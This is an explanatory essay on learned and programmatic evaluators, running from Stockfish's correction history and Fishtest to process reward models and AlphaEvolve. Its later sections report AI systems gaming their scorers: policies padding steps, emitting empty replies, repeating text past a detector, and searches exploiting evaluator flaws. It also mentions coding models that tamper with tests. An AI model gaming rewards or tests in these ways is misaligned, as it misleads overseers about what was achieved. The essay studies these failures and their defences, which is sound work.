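Correction history improves the evaluation in the positions the search visits, without retraining. The engine normally clears the correction tables before a new game, so a bad correction doesn't last long. But the engine measures corrections against search results, which come from the same network applied to positions a few moves later. If the network misjudges all of those positions in the same way, the search result matches the static evaluation and the table records no error.

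### Accepting changes on the results of games

Stockfish's developers judge each change by playing games between versions with and without it, because a network that matches its training scores more closely, or an engine with a cleverer correction, does not necessarily play better. The games run on volunteers' computers through a system called Fishtest.

Most changes affect playing strength so little that a fixed number of games would be either too few to detect the effect or many more than needed. Fishtest therefore uses a sequential test, which checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are clear enough. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change gains 0.5 points and that it gains 2.5. At each check, it calculates the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the larger gain than under the smaller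 one.

The test passes if the ratio reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These bounds follow from the error rates the developers accept. They want the test to pass 95% of the time if the larger gain is real and 5% of the time if the smaller one is. A pass should then be 19 times as probable under the larger gain (0.95/0.05), and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.944. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine developers, points out that a pass means only that the true gain is more likely to be near the larger value than the smaller one, so it does not measure the gain.

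A change to correction history in October 2025 shows how much evidence a small improvement needs. It made the size of an update depend on whether the evaluation had been too high or too low. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725* (2025), the change first passed a test of 165,184 short games. It then played 243,234 longer ones, winning 62,765, losing 62,029 and drawing 118,440. Counting draws as half, it scored

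(62,765 + 59,220) / 243,234 = 50.15%

A score of s corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)), which here is about 1.05 Elo. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.65 Elo.

Fishtest plays games in pairs, with the same opening and the colours reversed. If an opening strongly favours White, each version tends to win once and the pair ends level. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the test therefore counts the five possible results of a pair instead of single wins, draws and losses. In the October test, 68,551 of the 121,617 pairs ended level. The variance of a pair's average score was less than half what it would have been if the two games had been independent, so pairing cut the number of games needed by more than half.

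The hypotheses use normalised Elo, which divides the gain by the spread of the results, so that the length of a test does not depend on how many games are drawn. The October change gained about 2.23 on this scale. For small gains, the log-likelihood ratio is approximately

games × (e₁ − e₀) × (gain − (e₀ + e₁)/2) / 347.4²

where e₀ and e₁ are the two hypotheses and 347.4 is 800 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. With e₀ = 0.5 and e₁ = 2.5, this gives 243,234 × 2 × 0.73 / 347.4², or about 2.95, just over the bound. The formula also shows why the test took so long. The measured gain was only 0.73 above the midpoint of 1.5, so each game added very little evidence.

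Developers use different hypotheses when they want to simplify the code. A simplification need not make the engine stronger, so they test whether its effect is nearer to +0.25 or to −1.75. In November 2025, a simpler rule for updating correction history passed such a test with 19 more losses than wins in 256,440 long games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1029* (2025). Without such tests, the program would accumulate rules that once seemed to help and that nobody had a reason to remove.

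| Change to correction history | Long games | Wins | Losses | Estimated gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 97,422 | 24,626 | 24,178 | 1.6 |
| Tables for other pieces, September 2024 | 10,626 | 2,826 | 2,560 | 8.7 |
| Updates that depend on the direction of the error, October 2025 | 243,234 | 62,765 | 62,029 | 1.05 |
| Simpler update condition, November 2025 | 256,440 | 65,854 | 65,873 | 0.0 |
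| Sharing between 64 threads, December 2025 | 15,504 | 4,045 | 3,826 | 4.9 |

These estimates come directly from the win and loss counts, and they are probably somewhat too high for tests that passed. A test is more likely to pass during a lucky run, and stopping then leaves that luck in the result. This is the optimizer's curse again. Fishtest uses a separate formula to estimate gains from sequential tests.

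Requiring changes to pass two tests keeps out most of the worthless ones. A change with no effect has a 5% chance of passing the short test and a smaller chance of passing the long one, so fewer than one in 400 should pass both. Developers submit so many changes, though, that some useless ones must have got through. Fishtest also checks for volunteers' machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest, since a faulty computer could corrupt the reference.

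Game results can also fail to reveal errors in how an engine evaluates rare positions. Suppose a change corrected a gross misjudgement of some rare kind of position, saving half a point in one game out of every 2,000. It would gain about 0.17 Elo, far less than these tests can reliably detect, but it could matter a great deal to someone who uses the engine to analyse that kind of position. Fishtest measures how well Stockfish plays against a near-copy of itself from a particular set of openings. Version 16.1 made that set ten times larger, with positions from the public database of the chess site Lichess, but the broader set still contains few of the rare cases.

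### Checking against solved endgames

Tablebases list the outcome with perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Programs calculate these outcomes by working backwards from checkmates. If a user has installed the tablebase files, Stockfish looks up the result during its search as soon as few enough pieces remain, and no longer depends on its evaluation in those positions.

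Chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a position that is winning in the tablebase may be drawn in an actual game. Stockfish consults the tablebase within its search only when the count towards this limit is zero. It also downgrades stored wins that the rule might turn into draws.

Tablebases can also be used to check a scorer that does not have access to them. Haque, Wei and Müller tested Lc0 against tablebases at the University of Alberta in 2021, in *On the Road to Perfection?*. They used nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, and took every position in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so slow wins were not penalised. They tested an early network and a much stronger later one, each with and without search.

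The six types of four-piece endgame contained about 20.6 million positions. The early network made a mistake in 10.0% of them when it chose the move it rated most promising, and in 0.83% when it used a search of 400 simulations, each of which adds one line to the search. The strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of positions without search and in 0.0035% (714 positions) with it. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network made no mistakes with search.

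The strong network without search did worse than its average on some types of position. Only 3.4% of queen-against-rook positions were draws, and the network failed to hold about 2% of those draws. In general, it made more mistakes in less common groups of positions. This fits the idea that a learned scorer is weakest where it has had the least data, though Haque and colleagues measured how common positions were in the tablebase, not in Lc0's training games.

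They also found positions where a small search replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. In one, White could win by advancing a pawn two squares, and the network slightly preferred that move. But it gave a higher value to the position after a king move that only drew, so the search kept choosing the king move for more than 1,600 simulations. By about 2,200 it had searched deeply enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on it played the pawn move. A small search can be worse than none if it relies on a wrong value and ends before reaching anything that corrects it.

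*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to a 1% sample of some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Lc0. Some of Stockfish's worst results were in drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where it made mistakes 9.6% of the time. In won and drawn positions from three of the four-piece endgames, the engines made far fewer mistakes when they could search up to 400 positions.

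The Stockfish figures need some caution because a handicap may have caused some of the mistakes. To make the engines comparable, Sadmine and colleagues set Stockfish to 2850 Elo, the highest rating it offered. Setting a rating in Stockfish turns on a handicap that can make it play a weaker move than the best one it found, with some randomness. Both studies also tested versions that are now several years old, so their error rates do not apply to current engines. The method remains useful because it can check a scorer on every position of a given type, including those that rarely come up in test games.

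### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side has far less material but the stronger side cannot break through. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a famous fortress by William Rudolph among its test positions. White gives up both bishops while making a series of pawn moves that drive the black king back and lock every pawn. Each side is left with a king and eight pawns, but Black also has two rooks and a bishop, a 13-point lead by Shannon's count. The game is still a draw because the black pieces cannot get past the locked pawns.

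Searching deeper does not help much with such a position. The stronger side can move its pieces about for dozens of moves without losing any, so the positions at the end of the search look as good as the one at the start. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, which usually protects chess programs from the harm that deep search does in simple models. Here the resemblance works against them because all the neighbours share the same error. The quiescence search has no captures to resolve, and correction history has little difference to record between the search result and the static evaluation.

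*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Lc0 built a fortress in a losing position against Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated its own position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a winning chance of over 99%, but the game was drawn. Without any search, a 243-million-parameter network from the paper, trained on Lc0's games, estimated a 76% chance of a draw and assigned 93% probability to playing the only move that held it.

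In another game, Lc0 advanced a pawn to trap a white rook that stood directly in front of a white pawn. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its score turned unfavourable to it only several moves later. To check that their network had detected the trap, Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn, without which the trap does not work. The network's preference for the trapping move fell from 37% to under 5%. Monroe and Chalmers chose these games as illustrations, so the examples show that such failures happen but not how often. The examples do suggest that a better scorer can solve problems on which more search helps little.

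Stockfish 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, which its developers attribute to correction history and other changes to the search. Correction history may help once some lines reach a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule. The pawns in a fortress hardly move, so all its positions share one entry in the pawn table, and evidence from a few lines quickly affects the evaluation of the others. But with the weights in the 2025 code, the largest possible correction is less than one displayed point, which is too small to turn a +7 evaluation into a draw by itself. Other changes must therefore account for much of any large improvement.

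Better evaluation probably contributes too. Version 18 added inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, which could make locked structures easier to recognise. Lc0's networks can recognise at least some fortresses, so training on their scores may pass on part of that ability. The developers have not published an error rate on a fixed set of fortresses, so it is hard to know how much of the problem remains.

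### Which safeguards need a final result

Several of these methods could work without knowing the true value of any position. A quiescence search needs a way to recognise unresolved tactics and a fast way to play them out. Training on a stronger engine's scores requires only that the slower computation be more accurate than the fast one. Correction history requires that a deeper search usually be closer to the truth than a shallow one. These assumptions about which of two estimates is better can fail undetected in a fortress, because both estimates are wrong in the same way.

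Fishtest and tablebases rely on the rules of chess to decide who has won, and no later analysis can overturn that result. The October 2025 test needed about a quarter of a million games to detect a difference of 0.15 percentage points between two versions, more comparisons than any human judge could make. If a long game takes three minutes, that is about 500 days of play, which volunteers' computers can share and finish quickly.

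Developers relied on final game results to design even the methods that work without them. Stockfish's developers adopted correction history after more than 226,000 test games, and they used games to tune its weights and find which parts they could remove. In a field without such results, developers could still build a similar correction, but it would be much harder to tell whether it helped.

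## Building a process reward model and combining its step scores

Stockfish's developers can settle disagreements about their evaluation function by playing more games. Developers of a process reward model (PRM) have no equivalent test for a single reasoning step, because an answer key covers only the final answer. They have to decide what a step score means, where to get labels, and how to combine the step scores into one number. All three choices affect which errors an optimiser can exploit.

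### What a step score means

A high score for a step can mean either that the step is correct or that a solution continuing from it will probably reach the right answer. Stockfish's score is of the second kind, since it expresses the chance of winning from the current position. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the term PRM for models that score a step's correctness, and call those that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer value models.

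In the fraction problem from the first section, the line 5x = 6x − 7 is wrong, but a strong model might notice the slip and still reach the right answer, 14, one time in five. On an olympiad problem, a sound first step might lead to the right answer one time in fifty. A value model would score the sound step lower than the wrong one. That ranking is sensible for deciding which solution to continue, but not for rewarding valid reasoning.

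### Labels from people and from rollouts

Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. They labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a poor idea that is technically valid. The labellers stopped at the first error, so they didn't have to decide whether a later step is "correct" when it follows logically from a wrong one.

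Such labels are expensive, and they cover the mistakes of whichever model wrote the solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a count. A language model called the completer starts from the step in question and writes several endings, known as rollouts, and a program compares their answers with the answer key. If c out of N rollouts are right, the step can receive either of two labels:

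soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

With eight rollouts per step, this method labelled about 440,000 solutions without human help.

A rollout label depends on the completer as well as on the step. Suppose a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it 10% of the time. With N rollouts, the hard label will be 1 with probability 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for four rollouts and 57% for eight. If the completer also succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step on a hard problem, four rollouts will mark that step as bad 66% of the time, and eight will do so 43% of the time. Using more rollouts therefore mislabels fewer sound steps on hard problems but more wrong steps.

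Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more. Soft labels came closer to the human marks with more rollouts, but PRMs trained on soft labels worked about as well as those trained on hard labels. The completer's labels were noticeably worse when its training data left out the questions being labelled, which suggests that rollouts are least reliable on new problems.

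### Model judges and agreement between methods

A third way to label steps is to ask a strong language model whether each one is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from all three sources and tested them in two ways. On the ProcessBench benchmark, the PRM had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. In the other test, the PRM picked one of eight solutions and was scored only on whether its final answer was correct.

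| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data. On the hardest problems, the PRM trained on the new rollouts located only 12% of errors and flagged errors in 46% of correct solutions, as one would expect if the completer often failed to reach the right answer from correct steps. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was biased towards leniency, passing 95% of correct solutions to these problems but locating only 22% of errors.

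The best-of-8 results nearly reverse this order, though the differences are small and a plain majority vote among the eight answers did better than any of the four, at 66.2%. The reversal is partly because models often reach the right answer through faulty steps. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a PRM can score worse for rejecting such a solution than for missing the fault. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct answers but faulty steps, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data caught 3.8% of the errors and the one trained on human labels caught 38.2%. Wang and colleagues also measured final answers, which may explain why they found that their automatic labels beat the human ones. They pointed instead to their larger dataset and to the human-labelled solutions having been written by a different model.

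Developers who choose a process reward model (PRM) by its best-of-n results can end up with one that behaves like an outcome reward model. In four of the open PRMs that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

To fix this, they kept a solution only when the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A PRM with 7 billion parameters, trained on a larger dataset filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5, while the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 when prompted directly to find errors. Rollouts and judges make mistakes for different reasons, so requiring agreement removes many of both kinds of mistake. It doesn't catch a wrong step that looks plausible and is easy to recover from, because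 both methods will accept it. The filter probably also discards a disproportionate number of hard problems.

Filtering also made hard labels much better than soft ones. The most lenient cut-off worked best. It counts a step as wrong only if all eight rollouts fail, which makes the label less of a forecast and closer to a judgement of whether the step is correct.

### What padding does to each rule

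How to combine the step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If each score is a forecast of whether the whole solution will succeed, multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly, so a five-step solution with a forecast of 0.8 at every step would get 0.33. The last forecast already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that using it alone worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people and judges.

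The rule also determines whether a model can raise its score by adding steps that are easy to get right, such as restating the question or checking a trivial sum. Suppose a solution has n steps with a mean score of m, and the model adds k steps that each score p. The last two columns of the table show a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 before and after the model adds four steps that each score 0.95.

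| Rule | Effect of adding k steps that score p | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | rises by kp, without limit | 1.90 | 5.70 |
| Mean | becomes m + (p − m) × k / (n + k) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Last | becomes p | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Product | multiplied by p^k, so it cannot rise | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | stays the same or falls | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Padding raises the mean whenever its steps score above the current mean, and the mean approaches their score, p, as more are added. In the example, four extra steps are enough to put a solution with an obvious error ahead of one whose steps all score 0.8. With a sum, any padding step with a positive score raises the total, even if that score is low.

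A minimum prevents a model from hiding a weak step among strong ones, but it leaves other routes open:

- A wrong step that the PRM scores at 0.9 does no harm to the minimum. Best-of-n then favours the solution whose worst step the PRM overrates most.
- A model can fold a doubtful claim into a longer step that looks sound overall, or leave out the difficult part altogether.
- Short solutions have an advantage. If the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, a correct three-step solution has a 14% chance of containing such a score and a correct ten-step solution has a 40% chance.
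- Padding costs nothing as long as it scores above the weakest step.

The product shares most of these weaknesses, although it does charge a little for padding.

Padding is a practical problem in reinforcement learning because a policy can learn to produce it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on the sum of its step scores plus a reward for the right answer. It learned to write long strings of short steps, some of them just a word or an emoji. The PRM correctly gave the closing steps of one solution low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 each, but they still added to the reward, and the total came to 146. The trained model was less accurate than one rewarded only for right answers.

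One of their remedies, called Clip, replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so every step contributes zero or less. With a threshold of 0.5, the example solution gets −0.3 with or without the padding. Another, called Delta, rewards the differences between neighbouring steps' scores. The intermediate scores cancel when these differences are added up, so the total doesn't grow with length. Both remedies made training more stable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another approach that uses a trained estimator of the scorer's bias to set a length penalty for each step.

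### Replacing the sum with a minimum in training

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return of a step is its own reward plus all later rewards, often with later ones discounted. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main reason why policies hack PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead. If a solution has step rewards r₁ to rₙ and the lowest is at step w, the return of step t is

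G(t) = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w

G(t) = 0 if t > w

Steps up to and including the worst one share its reward, because they led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they cannot change the minimum. The method needs no new training algorithm. It multiplies each reward by a weight that is largest for the lowest rewards, then adds them up as usual:

new rᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

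As the temperature T approaches zero, the total approaches the minimum. The experiments use T = 0.1, which gives the example solution a total of 0.202 before padding and 0.204 after it.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on Lightman's human labels and used it to train three models on about 8,000 competition problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30 across five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. An example from training shows how this can happen. Three introductory planning steps had high scores, and the faulty calculation that followed had low ones. Summing the scores made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead made all the steps less likely, most of all the first wrong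 one.

When step scores were combined by taking their minimum, the PRM alone reached about the same accuracy as checking every final answer, in roughly 30% of the updates. The best results came from using the PRM on all problems and also checking the final answers to a random tenth of them.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | All answers checked | PRM and a tenth of answers checked |
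|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The headline average of 53.3 depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The combined method solved nine more of them than training on checked answers did, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between the two averages. The gain for the general model in the first row is more convincing because it is spread over four of the five benchmarks. All these figures are from the best saved version of each model, and picking that version requires knowing the right answers.

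Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed. For one model, the share of correct answers dropped sharply around update 270 while the PRM's reward went up. The policy had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM of this type scores each step from the text up to that point, and nothing in that text shows that the solution is about to end. No step in such a reply is wrong, so the minimum step score is high. Checking answers against the answer key stopped this failure because these replies do not match it.

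Another failure came from the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from each return. When Cheng and colleagues calculated this baseline per step, it penalised solutions with many steps, and the policy learned to put everything into a single step. Calculating it per token, the word-sized unit in which the model writes, removed that incentive.

Checking final answers has limits too. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to solutions flagged by a repetition detector did not help much, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

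A sum can also resist padding if no step can add to it. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) train a scorer to estimate h(t), the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step t given that the earlier steps were correct. The product of 1 − h(t) over all steps is then the probability of a correct answer. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), which is never positive, so padding cannot raise the sum of the rewards. That sum is the logarithm of the product, so the method keeps Lightman's aggregation rule but trains the step scores so that their product predicts the outcome.

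When the policy trained without checked answers, this method averaged 48.5 across six benchmarks in the paper's experiments, compared with 42.2 for PURE and 43.7 for training on checked answers alone. Adding checked answers raised its average to 49.7. The method's runs showed no sign of the repetition that ruined training with an ordinary PRM. But an answer with few steps still has few chances to lose reward, so the method protects against empty replies only if the scorer gives them a high probability of being wrong.

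### Combining step scores with an answer check

For problems with an answer key, a PRM is useful only if it adds information that checking the answer doesn't provide. If the reward is a weighted sum of the process score and the answer check, a policy can offset a low score on one with a high score on the other. *ReCode* (2025), which trains models to write programs, therefore adds the process score only if the program passes its tests. The process score can then rank correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning, but it cannot rank a wrong solution above a correct one. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) leaves the PRM out of the reward and uses it to choose which sampled solutions to train on.

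*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives wrong solutions process scores only relative to each other. If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, subtracting their average leaves +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The policy learns which attempt was better, and if the PRM overrates all fluent but wrong solutions by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error. The method also gives less weight to unstable step scores.

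GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, can provide some feedback on steps even without a PRM. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that this happens when several answers begin identically. If six answers share a first step and three of them are right, the algorithm in effect scores that step by its success rate of one half, which is the soft label from rollouts.

This feedback disappears when every answer in a group is wrong, because all the scores are then zero and subtracting the average leaves nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers will contain no correct one 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every answer wrong on 45.6% of the problems in a standard competition set, and on 39.9% after one pass of training.

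VeriGate uses the PRM only for groups with no correct answer. Each step in these groups gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, normalised within the group as usual. If any answer in a group is correct, VeriGate trains on the answer check alone.

On grade-school problems, the small model scored 71.1% with ordinary GRPO and 72.1% with VeriGate. Its score fell to 67.7% when Agrawal and colleagues used the step scores on every problem, and to 31.2% when they replaced the answer check with the product of the step scores. Using that product only in groups with no correct answer brought the score back to 71.0%. This restriction seems to matter more than how the step scores are combined. VeriGate raised the average score across six benchmarks by about 3 percentage points for the small model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The reported improvements of about 20% and 12% are relative,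 and much of them comes from small tests with low starting scores.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing from a habit that shifts or scales all the summed scores in a group by the same amount. But padding a single solution changes only that solution's summed score. The first step of the padded example would be worth 5.7 instead of 1.9, so the policy could still learn to pad from a group where every solution is wrong.

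They also scored solutions to hard problems with a second PRM that was not used in training. Solutions from the policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the training PRM but only 0.03 on the second. Solutions from the VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its gains carried over better to the second PRM. Each policy still got fewer than 2% of these problems right.

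## Scores computed by programs and proof checkers

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned scorer. To score a packing of circles in a square, for example, a program can add up the radii and check for overlaps, without labels or training data. It applies the same rule to every candidate, including those unlike any seen before. But the rule may differ slightly from what its author intended, and a search can find that difference just as it finds a learned scorer's errors.

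### How AlphaEvolve uses its evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. In each round, the language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs in a population, the evaluator runs and scores them, and the highest-scoring become the basis for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tested the system on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way to place 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, all touching it, one more than the previous record.

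In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for constructions. Each program has a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best construction it finds. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Both levels of search optimise against the evaluator, since each program selects constructions by score and AlphaEvolve then selects programs by score.

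### Errors that the search exploited

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of the area under it. Their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically and accepted any function the language model proposed. Every run ended with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. Numerical integration samples a function only at certain points, so it underestimates the area under a function that is small at those points and large between them. They would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so a program can find the minimum exactly from a finite list of values.

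Another problem was to find the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles in a graph, given the share of pairs that are joined. A graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's triangle share against its edge share, connected neighbouring plotted points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area under the lines. The area soon fell below the true minimum.

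The true curve bulges upwards in places, and straight lines between points on it cut off the bulges. If half of all pairs of vertices are joined, a graph need not contain any triangles. If two-thirds are joined, triangles make up at least 0.222 of all triples. Halfway between these points, the straight line is at 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. The search had placed its points where the lines cut off the most area.

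The repaired evaluator uses two facts: removing edges never adds triangles, and adding edges raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in the edge share. Each graph therefore gives an upper limit for the curve on both sides of its own point. In the example, the limit at the halfway point is 0.222, far above the true value. But the total area can no longer fall below the true area, so the search can improve its score only by supplying better graphs. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

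The researchers noticed this exploit because the mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact minimum. If the problem had been open, they could have mistaken a score slightly better than the true minimum for a discovery. But a surprising result does not always mean that the evaluator is faulty. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the researchers believed was the complete answer, and they found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions.

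An evaluator can also leak the answer. In one guessing game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by asking simple questions of a language model that had access to it. Scoring each program took hundreds of calls to the model, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap one. Some wordings led it to repeat the hidden formula, and the highest-scoring programs were the ones that got it to do this fastest. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model still often gave wrong answers.

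In a logic puzzle, cheap language models played three guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. A logically perfect strategy earned an average of $83 out of a possible $110, because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. The search eventually found questions that manipulated the models into abandoning their roles, and reached $110. An evaluator that depends on a language model has the weaknesses of a learned scorer, even if the rest of it is exact.

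### Building stricter evaluators

Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits, and a search can exploit the rounding. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared two evaluators, a fast one that rounded and a slower one that calculated with exact fractions. On another, which required checking whether points lie exactly on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but excluded some valid arrangements.

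A score that counts only exact successes can make a search harder to guide. One problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other. An evaluator could count how many of the 21 pairs touch, but this would not distinguish a pair that nearly touches from one that is far from touching. The researchers instead used a continuous score. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch when their axes are 2 apart, so the evaluator added up the squared differences between each pair's axis distance and 2. To prevent the search from exploiting rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders, it also required all contacts to lie within a cube of side 100. For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the total error to about 10^-23 in two hours. For eight, it got no lower than 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible but does not prove it.

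A tiny numerical error doesn't prove that an exact solution exists. For the 593 spheres, the evaluator added up the overlaps, and rounding can keep this sum from reaching exactly zero. The researchers accepted a total below 10^-20 because a mathematical argument could then show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. For another problem, about distributing points evenly on a sphere, they accepted errors below 10^-8 and described the results as high-precision candidates. They left certification to future work with interval arithmetic software such as Arb, which represents each number by a range guaranteed to contain the true value.

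If computing an exact score takes too much computation, an evaluator can use a conservative estimate. One problem asks for the largest solid that fits through a corridor with two turns. The evaluator moved the solid in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, while the researchers' best estimate was 1.84.

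Penalties for broken constraints need similar care, because a search will favour solutions that break a constraint if doing so raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it. In a problem about sets of whole numbers up to N, the score was the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The first part cannot exceed 1 and any violation subtracts at least 1, so every set with a positive score is valid.

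### Google's checklist

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives AlphaEvolve users a list of checks. Each one catches a particular kind of error and leaves others.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the winners on held-out data | Programs fitted to the cases used during the search | Errors in the scoring rule, which apply to new data too |
| Fix the evaluator's random seeds | High scores from a lucky draw of test cases | Programs fitted to that particular draw |
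| Run a program twice on the same input | Programs with random output, which may score well by luck | A program that always repeats one lucky output |
| Measure the running time | Stored answers, which take only microseconds | Stored answers in a program that also does slow, irrelevant work |
| Compare the code outside the evolved part with the original | Changes to the code that surrounds the candidate | Exploits inside the evolved part |
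| Reject programs that use certain system functions | Attempts to inspect or run code outside the task | Exploits that need only ordinary arithmetic |
| Keep the scoring code where the language model cannot see it | Programs written around a flaw visible in that code | Flaws that trial and error reveals |

Google Cloud also advises users to raise a penalty substantially if the search ignores a constraint, and to lower a sub-score's weight if the search improves it at the expense of the others. Finding suitable weights may take two or three trial runs.

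Held-out tests matter most for programs meant to handle new inputs. Georgiev and colleagues evolved a program for tiling square grids and scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. The program was optimal for those grids but unreliable for other sizes. The need for the timing check also depends on the task, because a stored answer is useless in a program that should solve new cases but fine if the goal is a single arrangement of spheres.

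Probably none of these checks would have caught the triangle exploit. The exploit gave the same result every time, needed only ordinary numbers and involved no test data. Hiding the scoring code might not have helped, since the researchers had not told AlphaEvolve which problem it was solving. Recalculating the score by a different method is a better safeguard against such errors. For a problem about overlapping triangles, the researchers computed areas with a geometry library and checked them by sampling many points.

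Software tests are evaluators too, and people who assess coding models have seen the models tamper with the tests or write code that recognises the test cases. Checking the surrounding code for changes helps with tampering, and held-out tests help with code that recognises test cases. Software that passes every test without these exploits can still be unusable.

### A fault in a proof checker

For some results, the researchers could replace numerical evidence with a formal proof. After AlphaEvolve found a construction for one geometric problem, two other AI systems proved that it worked and translated the proof into Lean, a proof assistant in which people write mathematics in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small central component, checks that each proof follows from the rules of logic.

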